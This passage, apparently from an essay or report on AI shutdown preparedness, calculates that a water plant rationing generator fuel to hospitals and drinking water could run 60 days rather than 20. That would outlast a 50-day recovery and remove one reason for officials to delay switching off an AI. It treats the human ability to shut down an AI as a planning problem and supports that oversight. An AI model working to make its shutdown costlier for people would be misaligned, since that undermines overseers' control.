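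Lengthening that period can be the easier of the two because it doesn't require anyone to keep a full manual workforce. The water plant described earlier has 20 days of generator fuel. If supplying only hospitals and drinking water cut its fuel use to a third, it could run for 60 days. That would be long enough to get through a 50-day recovery without help from its neighbours, so the officials deciding whether to switch off the AI would have one less reason to wait.
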